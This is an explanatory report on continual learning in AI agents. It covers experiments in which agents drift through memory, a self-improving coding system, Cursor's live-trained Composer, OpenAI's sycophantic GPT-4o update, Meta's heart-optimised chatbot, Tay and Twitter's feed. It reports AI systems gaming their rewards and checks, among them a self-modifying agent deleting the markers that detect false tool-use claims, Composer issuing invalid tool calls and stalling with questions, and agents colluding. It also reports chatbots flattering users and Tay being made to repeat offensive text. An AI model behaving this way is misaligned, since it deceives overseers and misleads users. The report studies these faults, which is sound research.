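The customer service agent changed because its memory contained evidence that a bad policy worked. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) isolated this mechanism in *Alignment Tipping Process*. Their agents make a decision, receive a reward, and get a record of both in the next prompt. The weights never change, so any change in behavior comes from the accumulated history.

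One experiment let agents choose between using a coding tool on a maths problem and reasoning without it. Using the tool carried a penalty 0.5 units larger, while a right answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a right answer by at least about 42 percentage points on easy problems, or 10 points on hard ones. A good agent would use the tool only on hard problems.

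After a run of easy problems, the agents also used the tool less on hard ones. The researchers had trained one version of Qwen3-4B to use tools appropriately, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Over five rounds, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The model without this extra training went from 54.8% accuracy to 50.3%, so the trained version lost its initial lead and ended less accurate. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%.

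Skipping a calculator breaks no moral rule, so calling this a loss of alignment is an exaggeration. But after a series of easy jobs, a safety check can look just as wasteful as the calculator. If an agent asks for approval 50 times and gets it every time, its history makes approval look like a formality, even though that history includes none of the cases the rule was made for.

In a second experiment, agents in groups of eight each decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, every colluder's capital grew by 20%. Otherwise, the colluders lost 20%, and agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore has a positive expected return whenever success is more likely than not. With a threshold of four agents, GRPO training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate rose again over three rounds. In one run, the number of colluders went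 from five to seven to all eight.

When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. So experience can also strengthen good behaviour, depending on what the environment rewards. The agents may not have seen colluding as wrongdoing. In the run that ended with all eight colluding, they reasoned about whether to share information or keep it.

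Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer limited protection, but their third experiment is more encouraging. Groups of agents bargained over a number, with some assigned to push it up and others to push it down. Ordinary models increasingly abandoned their roles over six rounds, while a version trained on examples of good and bad role-following had consistently few violations. The effects of training can evidently persist through later experience in some settings, but these experiments don't establish which ones.

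Agents can change without any reward. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), identical copies of an agent gave different answers to a personality questionnaire after interacting with others. The shift remained when the researchers removed randomness from the answers. It also remained when they stored word-for-word excerpts of the conversations instead of extracted notes, so faulty summaries are unlikely to be the cause. But a personality score doesn't measure safety, since an agent could become more extraverted without becoming more dangerous.

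*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a homework experiment by Wang and colleagues in which the undesirable behaviour, hiding signs of AI writing, was what the student using the agent wanted. The agent's success at this is therefore not evidence of a new general aim. A better test would be to give the trained agent to someone who didn't want to hide AI use and have them ask it directly who wrote the essay. If it lied, the habit would have carried over to other users.

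### Does behaviour diverge after 1,000 interactions?

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes to Lam and colleagues a simulation in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. Developers would know when to retest if drift always became serious after a certain number of interactions, but Chu warns that this figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real inputs may vary more or less than simulated ones.

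*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), the work cited for the figure of 1,000 interactions, contains no such estimate and no simulation. It presents a conceptual design for safer memory and a short mathematical argument about how errors build up when an agent keeps summarising its own notes. In its example, a user likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite turns this into liking spicy food, another into loving very spicy food, and eventually the agent recommends ghost pepper wings.

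They measure the drift of a memory after T updates as

drift = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K_true))

M_T is the current memory, K_true is an accurate record, and E turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The function sim measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, so identical texts have a drift of zero. If each update adds at most ε of error, the total after T updates is at most about T × ε. If the system corrects its memory against an untouched log every N updates, the limit is about N × ε, plus any error the correction leaves. With an invented ε of 0.001, the limit after 1,000 updates is about 1 without corrections and about 0.05 with a correction every 50 updates, plus any such remaining error.

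These are upper limits, and real errors might be smaller or partly cancel out. Lam and colleagues hypothesise that uncorrected memories drift in a roughly straight line, but leave this for others to test. Their argument also assumes that the correction works, which is the difficult part in practice. And it concerns the text of the memory, whereas Chu's claim concerns behaviour. E might give similar numbers to a note that approval is required and a note that it isn't, although an agent would act very differently on them.

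Another paper that Lam and colleagues cite, *Agent Drift* (2026), reports an actual simulation of drift, but its figure is far lower. Across 847 simulated workflows, a stability score fell below the chosen threshold after a median of 73 interactions. The paper also projects that drift speeds up, with the score falling by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. By 500 interactions, drift had affected 53.2% of the simulated financial analysis systems and 31.8% of the enterprise automation systems. These results depend on how the simulation makes agents respond to experience, so they are not measurements of deployed systems, and nothing connects them to the figure of 1,000.

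In experiments with actual language models, the number of interactions before an agent changed varied widely. The customer service agent changed at round 60, and some of Han and colleagues' agents changed within three rounds. What happened to the agent seems to matter more than how many interactions it had, so a developer should not treat the first 1,000 interactions as a safe period.

### Systems designed to improve themselves

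In the experiments so far, agents mostly changed their notes and habits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a system that rewrites the program around the model. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so this system tries changes and keeps a growing archive of the results, somewhat as evolution does.

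It starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and then repeats a loop:

1. The system chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, producing a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems.
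5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Weaker agents are worth keeping because a feature that doesn't help yet may become useful in combination with a later one. After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when it had no archive or when the agent doing the rewriting could not be improved. The underlying language models stayed frozen throughout, so the gains came from changes such as better editing tools and better ways of handling long files.

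The loop selects for coding ability, and an agent can join the archive without passing any test of its conduct. The researchers also reported reward hacking by one agent. Its task was to stop falsely claiming that it had used tools, but it got a good score without solving the problem by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect false claims. People could trace this because the edit was in readable code.

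The system ran in a sandbox with human oversight. It learned from benchmarks before anyone used it, so it is not a continual learner as this report uses the term. It also could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Later projects have relaxed these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. That is much closer to learning in use, because the agent works with the changed tools without a separate testing stage first.

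SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), changes the model's weights instead. The model reads a passage and writes training material based on it, called a "self-edit". The system fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, then tests whether it has learned the content. Self-edits that lead to better results earn a reward, so the model gradually gets better at writing them. This takes a lot of compute because each self-edit has to be judged through a round of training and testing.

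The researchers also gave SEAL a stream of passages, each prompting a new self-edit, and retested it on earlier passages. Its performance on those gradually declined as the edits accumulated. The researchers had added nothing to prevent this, so the result is a baseline, not the best such a system could do. It still shows that a model can write good individual lessons and forget them as it learns later ones, another case of catastrophic forgetting.

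### Inspecting, undoing and copying the changes

A reviewer can read SEAL's training material but not the resulting weight changes, so they could approve every self-edit and still not know what the model had learned. For example, the Absolute-Zero models became less safe even though there was no explicitly harmful data for a reviewer to remove.

Text updates are easier to inspect than training updates. Researchers could trace the customer service agent's collapse to one refund, whereas nobody could identify a single training step that ruined Absolute-Zero. But reading a change doesn't always reveal its consequences. The coding strategies came from ordinary work, and AFlow's new workflow looked harmless until the researchers tested it with harmful requests.

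A text update is also easier to undo, provided somebody removes all of it. If an agent's weights are frozen and staff restore its original instructions and empty its memory, the model receives the same input as before and behaves the same way, apart from random variation. Restoring only the visible instructions may not be enough. In a preliminary experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent worked under an edited description of itself and accumulated 50 memories. When the researchers restored the original description but left the memories in place, the agent's output still differed from the unedited agent's almost as much as before. The leftover memories are a plausible cause. However, the experiment measured differences in wording, and differently worded answers can mean the same thing.

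Developers can also fully reverse weight updates if they have kept the tested checkpoint. Removing one bad lesson while keeping the rest is difficult. When lessons are stored as text, staff can try deleting the note about refunds, but they would also have to find any later notes based on it. The usual remedy for a bad lesson in the weights is more training, which only partly repaired the Absolute-Zero model.

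Changes stored as text are the easiest to copy. Zhang and colleagues found that the features their system had invented also helped when they switched to other language models, whereas a weight update normally fits only the model it came from. A company could therefore carry useful skills over to its next model without training them again. It could just as easily carry over the old model's mistakes, such as a tool with a security hole, even if the new model had excellent test results.

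## What happened when deployed systems learned from their users

A few companies have trained deployed products on their users' behaviour, and some later described what went wrong. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these cases involved real users. None of the products was a general-purpose model that learned continuously, but the table starts with the one that came closest.

| System | What changed | How often | What it learned from |
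|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer, 2026 | Weights of a coding agent | As often as every five hours | Customers' responses to its work |
| Cursor's Tab, 2025 | Weights of an autocomplete model | About every two hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights of a general chatbot | A single update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Weights of two test versions of a chatbot | Separate training runs | Heart reactions |
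| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Conversations on Twitter |
| Twitter's feed, 2023 | Which posts each user saw | As users' behaviour changed | Replies, reposts and time spent on a post |

### How Cursor trains Composer on its customers

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, with "real-time RL" (reinforcement learning), in which people's use of one checkpoint supplies the training for the next. A cycle has five steps:

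1. Software on customers' computers records how they respond to Composer's work.
2. Cursor's servers gather these responses and convert them into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Automated tests check the new checkpoint for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it.

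The whole cycle takes about five hours, and everyone who gets the new checkpoint shares the update.

Cursor has not disclosed exactly what it rewards. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, research lead Federico Cassano said only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about something the model produced. He declined to describe the reward signal used to train Composer 2.

The main reason to learn from customers is that customers are hard to simulate. Engineers can build a convincing copy of a programmer's computer, but a simulated programmer will react differently from a real one, and a model trained on simulated reactions will learn some wrong lessons.

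Live training gives noisier feedback than simulation, where a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and engineers can compare the attempts. A customer's request yields only one attempt, so each update needs a great deal of feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of Cursor's training infrastructure, added on the podcast that a strange answer in simulation only wastes computing time, whereas a live one spoils somebody's work. Cassano said live training can therefore only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one long enough to teach it anything.

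The five-hour cycle also has a technical purpose. The training method works best when the data comes from the version that engineers are updating. Otherwise, the update corrects choices the current model may no longer make, and Jackson and colleagues say this makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor added a week of human testing to each cycle, it would have to leave its training hardware idle that week or train on data from an outdated version.

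Jackson and colleagues describe the automated tests only as a check against the previous checkpoint, so the tests may also miss slow drift. Cursor hasn't said whether it compares each checkpoint with a fixed early version as well.

### What Cursor gained

Cursor first used live training on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the user accepts is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

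0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when p is above 25% and otherwise staying silent. To train it, Cursor estimates the direction in which to move the weights:

∇J = average of [∇ log π(a | s) × R(s, a)]

Here J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward that followed. Actions with positive rewards become more likely, and those with negative rewards become less likely.

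Cursor's new Tab autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from withholding suggestions they would have rejected. Cursor wanted this because bad suggestions are distracting.

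The company tested the updated Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. With the update, edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. If the 2.28% is a relative increase, it would raise a rate of 80%, for example, to about 82%.

Those gains are modest, and nobody outside Cursor has checked them. The company has not published sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to the customer reactions that the training rewards, so they would probably improve even if the model had learned to please customers in some unhelpful way. For example, if an agent avoided difficult edits, more of its remaining edits would survive. Composer did learn to avoid difficult edits at one point, though Cursor hasn't said whether this was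 before or after the test.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Jackson and colleagues disclosed two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

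Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt averages −0.6. The engineers throw away examples with broken commands, so a broken command scores 0, which is better. The training never rewarded broken commands directly, but it kept making real attempts at hard tasks less likely. The probabilities of all the model's possible actions must add up to 1, so other actions had to become more likely, and broken commands carried no penalty.

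Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken commands in the training data as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken command would then lose the model 1 point, so a real attempt would score better on any task the model had some chance of completing.

The other case was harder to recognise as cheating. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however few edits the model made. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply.

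The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised. They haven't published the new reward, but one possible fix is a small penalty for asking questions. If a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 and a question scores 0, the model does best by asking whenever its chance of getting the edit right is below 50%. If a question loses 0.4 points, the model should ask only when that chance is below 30%. A much larger penalty would lead the model to make edits when it ought to ask.

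Cursor has not said how long either habit lasted or how many customers encountered it. In both cases it describes changing the training and continuing, and does not mention restoring an earlier checkpoint. This approach suits a product that gets a new version every few hours, but it relies on the next rounds of training to remove the habit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also harder to get away with. A simulated benchmark gives a model that cheats a higher score, while customers with work to do will object, so each hack serves as a bug report. This is plausible for programming, where code that doesn't work soon causes trouble. But a statistic revealed the needless questions, and any one of them might have looked sensible to the customer who received it. The argument also depends on the reward reflecting what customers want, and in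 both cases it didn't.

Cursor is now adapting the method to longer jobs, where a customer might look at the result only after several hours. Feedback will be rarer, but it will be about finished work instead of a single edit. Cassano expects this to lengthen the time between updates again. The company is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would give it more models to test.

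### The flattering GPT-4o update

Programmers can usually tell when an agent has failed to do its job, but people who ask a chatbot for advice have a harder time telling when the advice is bad. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that exploited this. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

This was an ordinary OpenAI update. GPT-4o had received five major updates since May 2024. The model's weights stayed fixed after the release, but part of the training signal had come from users.

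OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes made at once, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. They included fresher data, better use of memory and an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

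Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.72. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.73 to 0.71. Two changes that each shifted 15% of the reward towards what users like would both pass if engineers tested them separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

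OpenAI had several chances to catch the fault before release:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically report flattery.

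The company went with the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, a decision it has since called wrong. The A/B test was weak evidence because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used as a reward in training. A model that had learned to seek approval rather than give good advice would do well on such a test.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after watching early use and reading feedback, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

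The rollback worked because OpenAI had kept a version whose behaviour it knew. A company working at Cursor's fastest pace would have released about a dozen more checkpoints between Friday and Sunday, each trained on conversations with a flattering model. It could still go back to the last version from before the fault, but it would first have to identify that version, and it would lose everything useful the model had learned since.

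OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. Composer's updates are too close together for such trials.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the flattery came from user ratings. Meta ran a cleaner experiment on its chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions that differed only in how heavily the reward weighted heart reactions, which users can attach to replies they like.

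Users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of replies, so the team trained a model to predict which replies would get one, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version, while the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

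Users gave heart reactions 9.7% more often at the lower weight and 28% more often at the higher weight than they did with the version that gave hearts no weight. If the starting rate was 0.1%, the larger increase means about 1.28 hearts per 1,000 replies instead of 1. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone.

Along with these gains, both versions scored worse than the baseline on helpfulness and safety, as measured by the models Meta used, and the loss of helpfulness was greater at the higher weight. In the paper's summary, helpfulness and safety are described as maintained, which is a generous reading. When the team pushed further for hearts, the model began ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to close a conversation, so saying goodbye is an easy way to get one.

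The experiment also showed that users' feedback can work against refusals. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, and the prediction model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate ones. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped. To counteract the bias, the team relied on the separate safety reward and a penalty that discouraged the chatbot from moving far from its starting point.

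Han and colleagues did find a use for the predictions other than training. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts after release. A company could therefore estimate how users will react to a new version before releasing it. But a high score is no evidence that the version is safe, and the team warns that relying on the predictions alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

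### What is known about Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case of users corrupting an AI system, but it is weak evidence about continual learning because Microsoft has not explained how Tay learned.

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft advertised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, 2016). The company had built filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users before the launch, but it took Tay offline within a day, after the chatbot had posted racist and sexist messages. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, wrote that a coordinated group had exploited a vulnerability that the designers had overlooked.

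Lee did not identify the vulnerability. *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016), an article in the student newspaper The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, reported that anyone could tweet "repeat after me" and have Tay repeat the message that followed. That would explain many of the offensive tweets without any learning, since a program can repeat words on command without changing.

Repetition may not account for all of Tay's offensive messages. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by repeating what users said and ended up generating offensive messages of its own. These might have come from updated weights, stored phrases, the conversation in progress or material already in its training data. Lee wrote that Microsoft expected "the AI to get better and better" through more interaction, but he could have meant automatic learning or improvements by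 Microsoft's engineers.

Microsoft undid the damage by switching Tay off. The company accidentally re-released it for a brief period on 30 March during testing, and it tweeted about drugs before Microsoft shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay shows that some users will attack a public chatbot within hours if they can make it say something outrageous, and a system that learns from conversations has to withstand these attacks from its first day.

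### A feed that learns from anger

Social media companies have much longer experience with systems that adapt to their users. Their ranking algorithms choose which posts each person sees, usually by predicting what that person will click on, share or reply to. As with Composer and GPT-4o, people's reactions are an imperfect guide to what they want.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them and, for comparison, the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in a single random order.

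The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets the algorithm chose.

When asked whether they wanted more tweets of the same kind, participants rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so a company that looked only at time spent would have thought its users were satisfied.

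When the team re-ranked the tweets by participants' stated preferences, the result was less angry and less partisan. But most of the decline in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Training a chatbot on considered ratings instead of quick reactions might similarly make it less inflammatory but leave it too agreeable.

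The audit examined the feed at one point in time, so it does not establish that the feed became angrier as it learned. Participants also had to install a browser extension, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, suggests how a feed could keep getting worse. It covered 715 American users in autumn 2024 and found that the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with their stated values. People often replied to posts they disliked, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from replies than from more common reactions, even though replies made up only 6.8% of users' interactions.

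X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed part of this. He did not comment directly to 404 Media for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but he wrote on X that predicting replies had been the biggest cause of infuriating posts. In July 2026 the company gave that prediction 15 times as much weight for friends' posts. He claimed that this reduced infuriating posts about tenfold, though nobody has independently confirmed the figure. If it is right, X corrected the fault as Cursor did, by changing what the system counted as success, but only after years of criticism.

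### Why a short record is only mildly reassuring

None of these systems is known to have caused a catastrophe. OpenAI ended the GPT-4o episode within days by restoring the old version, and Cursor apparently corrected Composer with new rewards. These cases are good evidence that companies can repair faults they have noticed, at least when they control the only copy of the system, but much weaker evidence about how often serious faults occur. Even if one product in four eventually caused a catastrophe, there would be an 18% chance that none of six products did. Composer has gone through many more than six updates, but it is a coding tool, so its safe operation is weak evidence about the safety of an agent with wider powers.

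The companies also chose what to disclose. Cursor had no known obligation to describe its model's reward hacking, while OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about a fault that so many people had seen. A company that privately found something worse would have less reason to publish it, and no company can disclose a fault it hasn't found. Outside researchers could audit Twitter's feed by collecting posts from users' browsers, but they have no comparable way to examine how Composer's weights change between checkpoints.

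The disclosed faults were also fairly easy to see once somebody looked. Composer's editing rate fell across all its customers, and GPT-4o flattered people in ordinary conversations. Manipulation of a small minority of users, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, would show up far less in the overall figures.

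## What companies sell, why buyers want it, and what researchers forecast

The faults at Cursor and OpenAI have not deterred investors. In November 2026 two young companies that sell continual learning to businesses, Trajectory and Noeri, announced funding of $45 million and $110 million. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than 20 start-ups with some version of the idea at the core of their business. Most of what they sell is frequent retraining, or edits to the notes, instructions and tools around a model. Very little of it is a model that changes while somebody is using it.

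### What the products change

Trajectory's customers connect an open-source model to their own software and collect feedback on its work, and Trajectory's platform retrains the model on that feedback, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The customers include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, Rogo, which makes AI for financial analysts, and Nvidia, which is also an investor. Trajectory has 18 employees and a valuation of $300 million. Sequoia Capital led the $45 million round.

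Accounts differ on how often Trajectory's models change. MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop* reported weekly retraining, with the goal of updating every hour or after every interaction. *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era*, from Baseten, which runs servers for Trajectory's models, describes new checkpoints arriving hourly. Ronak Malde, Trajectory's chief executive, made more modest claims in a talk described in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026). He called the present stage "pseudo-continual learning" because data arrives continuously but the company trains on it in offline batches and then re-uploads the model. He said a complete system for immediate learning was still far away.

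Noeri, founded in 2026 by Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, offers to change more of the system. It says its software studies a firm's data and work, then proposes changes to the instructions, skills, tools, choice of model for each step and, where worthwhile, the model weights. The software explains each change and sends it to a person for approval. Inc. Russia notes that Noeri has not disclosed its revenue or number of paying customers.

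RELAI (2026) launched its product in June with $6.9 million in total funding. When an agent gets something wrong, the software builds a replayable version of the situation, looks for the cause and makes the smallest lasting fix, such as a new prompt, a corrected memory or a code repair. RELAI lists models among the things it improves, but none of its example fixes updates a model's weights.

Datawizz is the most conventional of the four. Its software turns records of a model's use into data for the next round of fine-tuning. For example, if a support worker edits a suggested reply, the edited version counts as the better one, and if a customer reopens a ticket, that counts as a failure. Datawizz (2026) says in its January announcement that "continuous" is configurable and does not mean always on. Its founder, Iddo Gino, adds that the goal is not to retrain more often.

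The memory features of the large assistants, such as the database of notes that Transformer describes for Claude, do not change the model's weights. The notes can change after any conversation. Users can usually delete them, but normally nobody approves a note before the software saves it.

| Product | What changes | How often | Who or what approves a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Weights of an open model, and the software around it | Weekly or hourly, depending on the account | Automated checks and a comparison on live users, possibly with customer approval |
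| Noeri | Instructions, skills, tools, choice of model, sometimes weights | Not disclosed | A person |
| RELAI | Prompts, tools, memory, workflow, code | After failures, with no published schedule | Automated tests |
| Datawizz | Weights of specialised models | Configurable | Automated tests and a staged release |
| Assistants' memory | Notes in a database | During ordinary use | Usually nobody beforehand |

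Trajectory decides where a lesson should go by how widely it applies, co-founder Arjun Karanam explains in *Continual Learning*, a talk at an event that Sequoia hosted. A lesson about a tool call that keeps failing for everybody belongs in the weights, while a lesson about one user's dislike of a feature belongs in that user's context. Karanam would like software to make this choice automatically, the way a computer decides where on a disk to put a file. This would be convenient, but customers would then need a way to find out which lessons they can still read and delete.

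### How one conversation becomes training data

Cursor needs a lot of feedback for each update because each live request yields only one attempt. Trajectory addresses this problem with self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher.

Suppose a user can't log in, and a support agent suggests a new password when it should have looked in the logs. Engineers run the same model over the transcript twice, once as it was and once with a hint in the context window telling it to check the logs. The hint changes the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Training then moves the model without the hint towards the probabilities it had with the hint. At each position in the transcript the loss is

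loss = −Σ p_hint(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over every word v that the model could produce, p_hint is its probability with the hint and p is its probability without. If the hinted model gives "logs" 80% and "password" 20%, and the unhinted model has these the wrong way round, the loss is about 1.33. It falls to 0.50, its minimum, when the two agree. A thumbs-down gives the engineers one number for the whole conversation, while this method gives a correction at every word.

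The hint can also reveal too much. If it states that the user's login token has expired, the model may learn to report expired tokens without checking the logs. Trajectory has another language model rewrite the hints to point to the logs without giving the answer. Malde says this works "decently well".

Malde reports that training became unstable on longer jobs, with 50 to 100 tool calls, in models with around 120 billion weights. The hinted model kept steering the transcript back to its preferred route, and the trained model picked up words such as "wait" and "but" until it hesitated more than it worked. It also began to abandon formats it had learned in earlier training. Trajectory now gives less weight to steps where the two versions disagree too much. According to Malde, a model trained with these remedies beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a test of long agent tasks, though he gave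 no scores. Formatting errors are minor in themselves, but developers teach formats and refusals at similar stages, so a company that sees a model lose its formatting has a good reason to test its refusals too.

### Why buyers want it

A frozen model has no information about events after its training data ended. This is the easiest complaint to understand, but it is a poor reason to change the weights. When a company leaves the stock exchange, even Karanam would put that fact in the context window. If a shop changes its refund policy, somebody can edit one document, whereas a weight update might leave traces of the old policy.

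Gradient Flow considers maintenance the strongest argument for continual learning. At present, when an agent fails, someone usually files a support ticket and an engineer adds a line to the prompt, but eventually the agent makes the same kind of mistake again. Such a system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. A fix can also break something that used to work, so a supplier that can turn each failure into a permanent test has something useful to sell even if it never updates the model's weights.

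Buyers also want a system that fits their own work. Karanam gives the example of the mathematician Terence Tao, who would probably not be the best accountant at an accounting firm on his first day. Much of what an experienced employee knows has never been written down as rules and exists only in years of corrections and examples. Harvey and Rogo use Trajectory to train models on particular kinds of contract and on set methods for valuing companies.

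How well this works depends on the feedback. Karanam calls thumbs-up ratings incredibly noisy, because programmers tend to accept whatever a coding agent does and discover several changes later that it broke everything. He prefers to learn from users' edits, undos and retries. These might encourage less flattery than OpenAI's ratings did, because a user who corrects an answer shows what was wrong with it. But they reveal only the mistakes that the user notices and wants to correct.

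The saving on computing can be large. Suppose a firm sends 20,000 tokens of background with each of 10,000 requests a day. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, those 200 million tokens a day cost $146,000 a year. Moving most of the background into the model's weights through training would save most of that money. A small model that has learned one job may also replace a large general one. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems* that Noeri's founders trained a small model to direct OpenAI's older models for a team of Stanford microbiologists. Choi says that it outperformed GPT-5 on that team's projects. This was one narrow use with no independent comparison, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025.

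Changing the weights also adds costs. To save time, many servers use a small draft model to guess the next few words and have the main model check them all at once. Baseten says the guesses get worse quickly when the main model changes and the draft model doesn't. If the draft model guesses four words at a time and its accuracy on each falls from 80% to 50%, the average output per check falls from about 3.4 words to 1.9. The supplier therefore has to retrain the draft model at every update.

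For sellers, the greatest attraction may be that customers become reluctant to leave. Use produces data that improves the product, which brings more use. Suppose an assistant handled 70% of a firm's cases correctly when it arrived and 85% after a year of learning. A rival that starts at 78% has the better model at the outset, but switching would leave the firm worse off until the rival reached 85%.

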